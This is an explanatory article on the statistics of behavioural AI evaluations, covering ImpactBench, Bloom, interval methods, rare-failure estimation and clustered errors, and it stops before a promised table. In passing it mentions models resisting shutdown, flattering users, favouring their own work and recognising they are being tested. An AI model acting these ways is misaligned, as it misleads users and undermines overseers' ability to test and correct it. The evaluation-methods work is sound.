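# Aggregating pass rates across models and metrics in behavioural evaluations of AI

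## From a judged conversation to a pass rate

A behavioural evaluation tests how an AI model acts in conversations or tasks, rather than what it knows or can solve. There is no answer key, as there is for a mathematics exam, to show whether a chatbot flatters its users or draws a lonely teenager away from friends. Evaluators therefore stage many conversations in which the behaviour could appear, decide whether it did in each one, and report the share that went well, called the pass rate. A single figure on a leaderboard may average thousands of these decisions across many behaviours, and choices made in the averaging can change the figure and sometimes the order of the models.

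Language models now do much of the work of running behavioural evaluations. One model writes the situations, another plays the user, and another judges the finished conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues for automation because evaluations take a long time to develop and then become obsolete when their text enters the training data of newer models or when models become too capable for the test.

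*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) includes every step from a judged conversation to a pass rate. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues staged 48,540 conversations with ten models to measure whether the models' behaviour supports or undermines their users' wellbeing.

### One conversation, start to finish

The basic unit of ImpactBench is the metric, a single behavioural criterion with a rule for what counts as a pass. ImpactBench groups 809 metrics into 26 benchmarks. Some metrics came from outside experts who answered an open call, and others from existing tests such as KORA, which covers risks to children. Claude Opus 5 turned the source material into draft metrics, and experts inside the project revised, merged or removed them. Each metric has a polarity, either positive, which passes when a good behaviour is present, or negative, which passes when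 a bad behaviour is absent. There are 460 positive and 349 negative metrics, and a high pass rate is good for both kinds.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues illustrate the design with a learner who cannot decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the model to choose. The metric is positive, so the target model (the model under evaluation) passes if it invites the learner to weigh the options against their own interests and priorities. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the scenario, which includes a persona, the person's reason for seeking help, a hidden goal of making the target model fail, and a list of anchors. An anchor is an aim for the simulated user at a particular turn, with no fixed wording. For example, the learner has to mention an approaching enrolment deadline at turn three.

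Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner. Before each message, it writes a private plan based on the target model's last reply and the next anchor. The software removes the plan, makes the message's capitalization and punctuation less tidy so that it resembles casual typing, and sends the message. The target model sees only the messages. For example, it might answer the opening question by comparing the two courses, and the learner might then say it wants a straight answer and mention the deadline. The conversation lasts at most six turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply. Claude Sonnet 5's instructions encourage it to persist and to change tactics when the target model deflects.

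Because the user improvises, no two target models face exactly the same words, which may make comparisons between them unfair. The anchors limit this variation. In a check on 48 scenarios, pairs of repeated conversations differed in whether they covered the scenario's objectives 6.1% of the time with anchors and 18.9% without them.

The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then reads the finished conversation, along with the metric's definition and an "interpretive clause", a few sentences on how to treat conflicting evidence, such as a model that encourages reflection early on and dictates a choice later. It answers yes or no on whether the behaviour occurred and justifies its answer in up to three sentences. In the course example, the judge checks whether the target model invited the learner to analyse the options. It would not be enough for the model to write a comparison by itself, because the learner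 would not have been invited to do any of the thinking.

The judge does not see the scenario, the simulator's instructions or the metric's polarity. It is therefore not told which answer is the good one, although it can probably infer this from the wording of many metrics, such as one about using pet names for users. A program applies the polarity afterwards, turning "present" into a pass on a positive metric and a fail on a negative one. If the same conversation had belonged to a negative metric about deciding on the user's behalf, and the target model had given in and said "take the programming course", the verdict would also have been "present", and the program would have recorded a fail. Judges make mistakes, and every mistake directly affects the numbers below.

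### From verdicts to a rate

Each metric has three base scenarios, which leave out the user's age, gender and ethnicity. Each base scenario then gets two versions, one with a user aged 13 to 17 and one with an adult, so that the undecided learner is in secondary school in one version and in adult education in the other. Every target model goes through every version once:

$$809 \text{ metrics} \times 3 \text{ scenarios} \times 2 \text{ ages} \times 10 \text{ models} = 48{,}540 \text{ conversations.}$$

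Each model has six conversations per metric and 4,854 in total, of which 2,760 belong to positive metrics and 2,094 to negative ones.

To write the pass rate as a formula, let $v_i$ be 1 if the judge found the behaviour in conversation $i$ and 0 if it did not. The outcome $y_i$ equals $v_i$ on a positive metric and $1 - v_i$ on a negative one. The pass rate over $n$ scored conversations is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i = \frac{\text{conversations that passed}}{\text{conversations scored}}.$$

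If the judge finds the behaviour in four of the six conversations on a metric, the pass rate is 4/6, or 67%, for a positive metric and 2/6, or 33%, for a negative one. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compute pass rates for positive and negative metrics separately and, in their main figures, weight every conversation equally.

With six conversations per metric, a model's rate on one metric can take only seven values (0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100%), and a single changed verdict moves it by 17 points. The same change moves the model's overall positive rate by less than 0.04 points. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ask readers to focus on results for individual benchmarks and metrics rather than the overall averages, but the rates for individual metrics are the most sensitive to a single verdict. Because each scenario was run only once, the results also can't show whether a conversation that failed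 would fail again.

### Turning graded scores into passes

ImpactBench's judge can only answer yes or no. In other evaluations the judge gives a grade, and somebody then has to decide which grades count as failures. One example is Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline with four stages. The researcher supplies a "seed", a configuration file with a description of one behaviour, any example transcripts, and the choice of models and settings. In the understanding stage, a model works out from the description what to measure and why it matters. In the ideation stage, it invents scenarios that might draw the behaviour out. In the rollout stage, it plays out these scenarios with the target model, simulating the user and any tool responses. In the judgment stage, a judge model scores each transcript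 from 1 to 10 for how far the behaviour was present, and a "meta-judge" writes a report on the whole set.

Bloom's main figure is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or more. For a general cut-off $c$ and scores $s_i$,

$$E_c = \frac{\text{number of runs with } s_i \ge c}{\text{number of runs scored}}, \qquad c = 7 \text{ in Bloom's published results.}$$

The behaviours in those results are unwelcome, such as going along with a user's delusions or resisting shutdown, so a low elicitation rate is good and $1 - E_c$ corresponds to the pass rate on a negative metric. Gupta and colleagues published rates for 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 runs per model and behaviour pair. The version of the tool in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* keeps the 1 to 10 scale and has the judge separately score the scenario's realism and signs that the target model recognised a test.

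Nothing in the data picks out 7 as the right place to cut, and the choice can decide which model looks better. Take two imaginary models with ten runs each, scored for some harmful behaviour:

- Model A: 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 9
- Model B: 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8

| Runs that count as showing the behaviour | Model A | Model B | Lower (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 5 or more | 40% | 80% | A |
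| Score 6 or more | 40% | 60% | A |
| Score 7 or more | 40% | 20% | B |
| Score 8 or more | 20% | 10% | B |
| Average score | 4.2 | 5.4 | A |

Moving the cut-off from 7 to 6 reverses the ranking of the two models. Model A behaves well most of the time and badly on occasion, while Model B is mildly bad nearly all the time. Which is preferable depends on whether the harm comes from rare severe cases or frequent mild ones, and no cut-off can settle that.

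Converting scores to pass or fail discards the differences between scores on the same side of the threshold. A 7 and a 10 both count as failures, and a 1 and a 6 both count as passes, while a 6 and a 7 get opposite results even though the judge may barely be able to tell them apart. Bloom can also report the average score, which keeps some of this information but can hide a rare failure. For example, nine runs at 1 and one run at 10 average 1.9, which looks like uniformly good behaviour.

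In one of Bloom's test suites, for example, Gupta and colleagues used a system prompt to make a Claude model display a quirk they call contextual optimism. In the meta-judge's report, 60% of the runs scored 1 to 3 and 24% scored 7 to 9. A cut-off of 7 therefore gives a rate of about 24%, while a cut-off of 4 would give 40% from the same transcripts and judge.

There is still a decent case for a high cut-off. Gupta and colleagues wanted to count severe instances, and their judge agreed with human labels most consistently at the two ends of the scale, so a cut-off in the middle would have rested on the judge's least reliable scores. A cut-off of 7 is closer to the more reliable top end, though it still depends on the distinction between 6 and 7. Evaluators who keep the raw scores can report the rate at two or three neighbouring cut-offs without rerunning the judge, so readers can see whether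 a ranking depends on the choice.

In ImpactBench, the judge applies the cutoff when it answers yes or no, so nobody can move it later without judging the conversations again. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that pass or fail simplifies behaviour that varies in severity. They also apply a second cutoff to whole metrics. In one of their breakdowns, a model "fails" a metric when it passes fewer than half of that metric's conversations, which means two or fewer out of six. A model that passes three of the six then counts the same as one that passes all six.

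### Conversations without a usable verdict

The pass rate divides by the number of conversations scored, which can be smaller than the number attempted. A connection drops halfway. The target model declines to take part. The simulated user wanders off the subject and never applies the pressure the test needs, or the judge returns text that the software cannot read as a verdict. An evaluator can leave such conversations out, count them as failures, or count them as passes. If a share $m$ of all attempts has no verdict and the pass rate among the rest is $p$, then

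$$\text{left out: } p \qquad \text{as failures: } p(1-m) \qquad \text{as passes: } p(1-m) + m.$$

Suppose a model attempts 100 conversations, 10 of them produce no verdict, and 72 of the remaining 90 pass. Its pass rate is 80% if the evaluator drops the 10, 72% if they count as failures and 82% if they count as passes. A second model that completes all 100 and passes 76 ranks below the first if the missing conversations are dropped, but above it if they count as failures. The gap between the highest and lowest possible rates always equals $m$, so a reader who knows how many conversations are missing can calculate the most they could change the result. On a single ImpactBench metric, where $n$ is six, one missing conversation leaves a gap of 17 points.

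No single rule suits every kind of loss. A network failure has nothing to do with the target model's behaviour, so the obvious remedy is to run the conversation again. A refusal is part of that behaviour, and dropping it would hide a real result. How the refusal scores depends on the metric's polarity. A target model that declines to discuss the two courses at all fails the positive metric, because it has not invited the learner to reason, but it would pass a negative one, because it has not chosen for the learner. A model that refused everything would score close to 100% on negative metrics and close to zero on positive ones, except the few where refusal is the desired response. This is a good reason to keep the two polarities separate, as ImpactBench does.

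ImpactBench's simulated user can end a conversation before the sixth turn, and if it stops before turn three, the learner never mentions the deadline. Fewer turns give the target model fewer chances to fail, which favours passes on negative metrics. In Bloom, an early end can instead be a sign of misbehaviour, because the rollout model stops once it judges that it has drawn out the behaviour being tested. In a test of whether models favour their own work, it stopped early in 45% of the runs that allowed 25 turns. Discarding those short conversations as incomplete would have removed many of the runs in which the target model seemed to misbehave.

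Evaluators sometimes drop conversations to clean the data. Gupta and colleagues started with 150 runs of the same test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and removed those that the judge had scored 7 or higher for being unrealistic, for being invalid as a test, or for showing that the target model knew it was being evaluated. The elicitation rate rose slightly, because the bias had not appeared in most of the discarded runs. Anthropic describes the filtering as an improvement to both the rate and the quality of the evaluation. Removing invalid runs is sensible, but a rise in the rate is not evidence that it became more accurate. The filter replaced the rate over all runs with the rate over runs that looked realistic and in which the model showed no suspicion. Anyone comparing two models has to apply the same filter to both and report how many runs it removed from each.

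Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give no rule for handling crashed or refused conversations in ImpactBench. They report scoring 48,540 conversations, exactly the number planned, so either none had these problems or the affected conversations were rerun or scored anyway.

Rules of this kind are part of the definition of what is measured. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), which covers tests that count a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, treats the chance of passing as "operational", meaning that it describes the complete pipeline, including the prompt, the resource limit, the rule for extracting an answer and the scorer. Changing the length cap or the program that reads the output changes which quantity is measured. In a conversation test, so does changing the six-turn limit or the rule about refusals.

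### What the pass rate estimates

Suppose a model passes 70% of its conversations. This observed rate can estimate at least three different quantities, or estimands, and its likely error is different for each. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model passes scenario $i$ on any given run. The rate on this test set is the average of $p_i$ over the scenarios in the set. The rate on all scenarios of this kind is the average over the much larger pool from which the scenarios might have come. The rate in real use is the average over the conversations that people actually have with the model.

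The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to sampling alone. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by recomputing a result on many random resamples of the data and measuring how much it varies.

*New Report*, a summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider pool "generalized accuracy". It accompanies a longer technical study, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy because they must account for which questions happened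 to be in the test. Some pairs of models differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The textbook calculation divides the spread of the results by the square root of their number. It gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

For example, if a test has two scenarios, one that the model always passes and one that it always fails, the model will score 50% every time the test is repeated. Its pass rate on those two scenarios therefore has no uncertainty. But if the scenarios are a sample from a pool of thousands, the same result provides almost no information about the pass rate across the pool.

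When a language model writes the scenarios, "all scenarios of this kind" also narrows to those that model would write from that prompt. Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant. Results also depend on which model plays the user. With the same scenarios and judge, a deliberately over-excitable target model and a normal one scored about six points apart on the ten-point scale when any of three other models played the user, but only about one point apart when GPT-5 did. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues want every Bloom result cited with its seed. ImpactBench's pass rates are likewise specific to scenarios written by GPT-5.6 Sol and a user played by Claude Sonnet 5.

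The gap between a test's pass rate and the pass rate in real use is even larger. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their scenarios controlled stress tests and warn that the failure rates do not estimate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use. Suppose a model passes 50% of conversations in which the user pushes hard for a direct answer, and 95% of those in which the user does not. A test made up entirely of pushy users gives a pass rate of 50%. If one real user in twenty pushes that hard, the rate in use is $0.05 \times 50 + 0.95 \times 95$, or about 93%. Calculating the rate in use from the test result requires the share of pushy users and the pass rate with everyone else, and a stress test measures neither.

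It is unclear how much harsher ImpactBench is than ordinary life. Experts inside the project rated the pressure on the target model as significant or extreme in 61 of 86 sampled conversations. But when Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared simulated users with and without the adversarial guidance, the share of failures was 39.8% with it and 35.9% without, a difference of 3.9 points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 12.0). That interval is compatible with both a sizeable effect and no effect. The comparison covered only 12 metrics and tested only the guidance, so it doesn't show how simulated users differ from real ones. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest pairing the simulations with naturally occurring conversations, such as those in the benchmark WildBench. These are closer to real use but less controlled, since nothing ensures that each model is tested in comparable situations.

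## The margin of error of a single pass rate

Even if a test's scenarios matched ordinary use perfectly, its pass rate would usually differ from the true rate by chance, because an evaluator can run only a limited number of conversations. A model with a true pass rate of 80% might pass 17 of 20 conversations one day and 14 the next. The margin of error describes how far the measured rate tends to be from the true rate.

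The basic formulas assume that the conversations are drawn at random from a large pool and are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Conversations that share a scenario or a metric are not independent, and ignoring this makes the margin too small. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that allowed for shared prompts were typically about four times as wide as those that did not. The formulas below still assume independence because the corrections build on them.

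### The standard error and the usual interval

Let $p$ be the true pass rate, and let $y$ be 1 if a conversation passes and 0 if it fails. The average value of $y$ is $p$. Its variance is the average squared distance from $p$. That distance is $1-p$ for a pass, which has probability $p$, and $p$ for a fail, which has probability $1-p$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of passes in $n$ conversations has variance $np(1-p)$. Turning the count into a rate means dividing it by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

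$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Nobody knows $p$, so evaluators put the observed rate $\hat{p}$ in its place. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. This gives the usual 95% confidence interval, also known as the Wald interval:

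$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

If a model passed 70% of ImpactBench's 2,760 positive conversations, the standard error would be 0.9 points and the interval would run from 68.3% to 71.7%. With 100 conversations and the same pass rate, the interval would run from 61% to 79%. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many conversations.

The usual interval can be impossible or misleading when a model passes nearly everything. For 19 passes out of 20, it runs from 85% to 105%. For 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 passes can't prove that the model never fails. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports impossible intervals of this kind in real results from a 20-question tool-use test by the software company LangChain. A single ImpactBench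 metric has six conversations, so only a result of three passes gives an interval that has any width and stays between 0% and 100%.

More conversations do not necessarily help. Bowyer and colleagues give a condition for when the interval leaves the possible range. It implies that the interval's upper end is above 100% for any test of 14 or more conversations with one, two or three failures. This holds even for three failures in 4,854 conversations, although the excess is tiny. The interval depends on having a reasonable number of both passes and failures, and a well-behaved model may produce very few failures even in a large test.

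### Intervals for small samples and extreme rates

The usual interval goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, and the formula gives too small an answer when that rate is close to 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead. It keeps every $p$ for which

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

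For example, suppose a model passes 19 conversations out of 20. If the true rate were 80%, the standard error would be 8.9 points, and the observed 95% would be 1.7 standard errors away, so 80% stays in the interval. If the true rate were 75%, the observed rate would be 2.1 standard errors away, so 75% is out. Squaring both sides and solving the quadratic for $p$ gives the two ends:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

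For 19 passes out of 20, the interval is about 76% to 99%. When every conversation passes, its lower end simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, which is 84% for 20 out of 20 and 61% for six out of six. So a model with a perfect score on an ImpactBench metric could still fail more than a third of the time.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026) counted how often Claude, Gemini and GPT models showed certain protective behaviours. It had 30 responses for each model and condition, and it used Wilson intervals because many of the counts were 0 or 30. The Wilson interval is 0% to 11.4% for 0 out of 30 and 88.6% to 100% for 30 out of 30, whereas the usual interval has zero width in both cases.

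The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation altogether by using exact binomial probabilities. If $X$ is the number of passes in a repeat of the test and $s$ is the number observed, the lower end $L$ and upper end $U$ satisfy

$$P(X \ge s \mid p = L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le s \mid p = U) = 0.025.$$

$L$ is the true pass rate at which a result this good or better has a 2.5% chance, and $U$ is the true pass rate at which a result this bad or worse has a 2.5% chance. When every conversation passes, $U$ is 100% and the first equation becomes $L^n = 0.025$, so $L$ is 83% for 20 out of 20 and 54% for six out of six.

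A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true rate was before the test. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible (a uniform prior), the distribution after $s$ passes in $n$ conversations is

$$p \mid \text{data} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+n-s).$$

The middle 95% of this posterior distribution is a credible interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way. The posterior also gives the probability that the true rate is above a chosen threshold. After 20 passes out of 20, for example, there is an 89% probability that the true rate is above 90%.

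| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 29% to 104% | 30% to 90% | 22% to 96% | 29% to 90% |
| 6 of 6 | 100% to 100% | 61% to 100% | 54% to 100% | 59% to 99.6% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 99.9% | 76% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% | 60% to 79% | 60% to 78% |

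The choice of method hardly matters for 70 passes out of 100, but with very small samples, the choice of prior can matter as well. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) describes the Jeffreys interval, which uses a $\mathrm{Beta}(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ prior that puts more weight on rates close to 0% and 100%. For 20 passes out of 20, this prior raises the lower end of the interval from 84% to 88%.

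### How often the intervals contain the true rate

A method's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which its interval contains the true value. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 95% and many evaluators each run 20 conversations with it. About 36% of them will see 20 passes, so their usual interval will run from 100% to 100% and miss the true rate. Across all possible results, the usual interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time. In the same example, coverage is 92% for the Wilson interval and the Beta posterior, and 98% for Clopper-Pearson.

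To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random from between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then calculated intervals for each of the 80,000 datasets by five methods, at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%.

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to their stated coverage even in the smallest datasets. The usual interval and the bootstrap fell well short of theirs, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. All five methods approached their stated coverage as the datasets grew.

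If a test has three questions and every true pass rate is equally likely, half of all such tests will end in three passes or three failures. The usual interval then has no width, so it misses any true rate between 0% and 100%. Its coverage therefore cannot exceed 50%, whatever the stated level. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling three passes always gives three passes.

The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. They therefore repeated the test with true rates concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, and again with the rate fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small datasets, which is a safer error than making them too narrow, and the problem faded fairly quickly as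 the data grew.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, using artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results. It recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at these sizes. Arawjo's software, evalstats, does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would rule out every individual ImpactBench metric. That may be too strict for a single pass rate, because a Wilson interval of 30% to 90% correctly shows that four passes out of six is very weak evidence.

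The Wilson interval is a good default for ordinary reporting. Its coverage can fall below 95% at particular true rates, as in the 92% example, so Clopper-Pearson is better when coverage must be guaranteed, such as when a developer must show that a model meets a minimum pass rate before release. The Beta posterior is useful when a decision requires a probability, or when earlier tests provide a defensible prior.

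*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises evaluators who have "a large number of questions" to calculate standard errors with the central limit theorem and extend the interval 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average. That condition at least partly explains the apparent conflict with Bowyer and colleagues, who agree that the theorem works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Both also consider the bootstrap a poor choice for a simple average, Miller because it is unnecessary and Bowyer and colleagues because it is inaccurate in small samples.

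They differ over tests of intermediate size. In a made-up example, Miller applies the theorem to a coding test with 164 questions, whereas Bowyer and colleagues would use another method below a few hundred. At that size, the choice of method makes little difference unless the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), with 300 cases and a pass rate of 88%, the usual interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%. But with 163 passes out of 164, the usual interval is 98.2% to 100.6%, while the Wilson interval is 96.6% to 99.9%. There is little reason to keep the usual interval for pass-or-fail data, since standard software calculates the Wilson interval in one line and the two converge in large samples. Miller's approach remains useful for graded scores, for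 which the Wilson formula does not work.

### What an error bar shows

Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each score and giving the number of questions. This is clear enough in a labelled table, but charts often show the standard error as a bar extending one standard error in each direction, which many readers will assume is a 95% confidence interval.

Under the normal approximation, a range of one standard error on each side of a measured pass rate contains the true rate about 68% of the time. If a model passes 80 conversations out of 100, the standard error is 4 points, so a one-standard-error bar runs from 76% to 84%, while the usual 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. If the bar is unlabelled, a reader may mistake it for the 95% interval and think the standard error is about 2 points, which would normally take nearly 400 conversations instead of 100.

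*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post by Arawjo, gives examples of how AI companies and research groups report uncertainty. Scale AI published averages with an unlabelled plus-or-minus figure. Anthropic described some of its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" but did not say whether they were standard errors or intervals at a particular confidence level. The only report Arawjo had seen with labelled 95% intervals was by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete.

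Doubling the error bar does not reliably give a correct interval for small samples. A perfect score has a standard error of zero, so the doubled bar also has zero length. The correct interval extends only below the score, because the true rate can't be above 100%. If the chart gives the numbers of passes and conversations, readers can calculate a Wilson interval.

### When a test finds no failures

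Safety evaluators often want to know how high a failure rate could be when they have not seen a single failure. Let $q$ be the true failure rate. The chance that $n$ independent conversations all pass is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

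Statisticians call this the rule of three. It puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, so it is slightly tighter than the two-sided intervals above. After 20 passes, the exact one-sided bound is 14%, compared with 17% from Clopper-Pearson. The approximation is poor for very small tests. With six passes, it gives 50%, while the exact bound is 39%.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 conversations without a failure, because $0.99^{298}$ is just above 0.05 and $0.99^{299}$ is just below it. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. If one conversation fails, the 1% bound takes 473 conversations in total. Passing all 100 conversations in a smaller test is weak evidence for the 1% bound, since a model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of doing so.

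A reported failure rate of "0%" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of conversations. It could mean no failures in 50, in which case the true rate could still be nearly 6%, or four failures in 1,000, rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about AI developers' published results. The trials counted must also be independent. In the paper's sample, one Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each, and one OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, so neither count can simply be used as $n$ in the formula.

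Deployed models handle so many requests that even a very low upper bound on the failure rate may not be reassuring. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means one failure a day on average, and bounding the rate at that level would take about three million conversations without a failure. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from far fewer runs.

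Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a single run can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely output, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%.

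To estimate such probabilities more cheaply, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, then gave each answer a weight according to how likely the original model was to write it. With $k$ answers $x_i$ from the unsafe version, the estimated probability of harm is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

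where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The estimate is then $0.5 \times 1/5{,}000$, or one in 10,000. Five hundred samples would include about 250 harmful answers, whereas 500 samples from the original model would probably include none.

Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and matching the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's activations and output probabilities, which outside evaluators of a commercial model usually lack. It also depends on the unsafe version producing the same kinds of harmful answer as the original.

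In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how risky the riskiest request in a large deployment would be. They estimated the probability that each test request would produce the behaviour, took the ten highest, and used extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to extend the trend to larger numbers of requests. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. The method assumes that test requests resemble deployment requests, and because it relies on ten values, a different sample of requests can change the forecast considerably.

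Adversarial prompts can find failures, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding a failure does not show how probable it is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, combine the search for failures with an estimate of their probability by searching in stages and tracking the probability at each one. Each stage is common enough to measure with a modest sample. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, the probability of an extreme answer is one in 1,000.

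Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of excessively long answers with as few as 200 runs. The method needs only a model's replies, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, such as answer length, to guide the search from one stage to the next, and a yes-or-no judge like ImpactBench's does not provide one.

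## Related conversations and repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator writes 50 scenarios and runs each one 20 times. The 1,000 resulting conversations are much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in general than conversations from 1,000 unrelated scenarios would be. If an approaching enrolment deadline pushes a model into choosing the learner's course on the first run, the model will probably do the same on the second, so the evaluator learns little about other scenarios from the repeat. The formulas for a single pass rate would overstate the evidence because they treat all 1,000 results as independent.

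A cluster is a group of conversations that share a source, such as a scenario or a metric, and so tend to pass or fail together. The loss of information depends on the size of the clusters and on the correlation $r$ between two conversations in the same cluster. The correlation is 0 if the conversations are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. For $n$ conversations in clusters of $m$, the number of unrelated conversations that would give the same precision is

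$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}.$$

With 50 clusters of 20 conversations, this effective sample size is 1,000 if $r$ is 0 and only 50 if $r$ is 1. If $r$ is one third, it is 136, and the standard error of a 50% pass rate rises from 1.6 points to 4.3. A Wilson interval that treats all 1,000 conversations as independent would then be too narrow.

### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators don't need to know $r$ in advance, because they can estimate the effect of clustering from the results. Miller borrows a formula from the social sciences. For every pair of conversations in the same cluster, it multiplies the two scores' differences from the average score. Let $T$ be the total of these products, with each pair counted twice. The clustered standard error for $n$ conversations is

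$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{T}{n^2}},$$

where $\mathrm{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error. A pair adds to $T$ when both conversations score above the average or both score below, and subtracts from it when they fall on opposite sides. If the conversations in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out and leave the ordinary standard error.

For example, a model goes through four scenarios five times each and passes 5, 5, 4 and 0 of the runs. It passes 14 of 20 conversations, or 70%, and the ordinary standard error is 10.2 points. The total $T$ is 12.8. Dividing by $20^2$ gives 0.032, and adding the ordinary variance of 0.0105 gives 0.0425, whose square root is 20.6 points. The clustered standard error is twice as large because the scenario that failed every time accounts for five of the six failures. (Four clusters are enough to show the arithmetic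 but too few for a real test. With only a handful of clusters, the formula tends to give too small an answer.)

In 2024, Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three question-answering tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM translates each school mathematics problem into several languages. The last column below shows how many unrelated questions would have given the same precision, calculated from the ratio.

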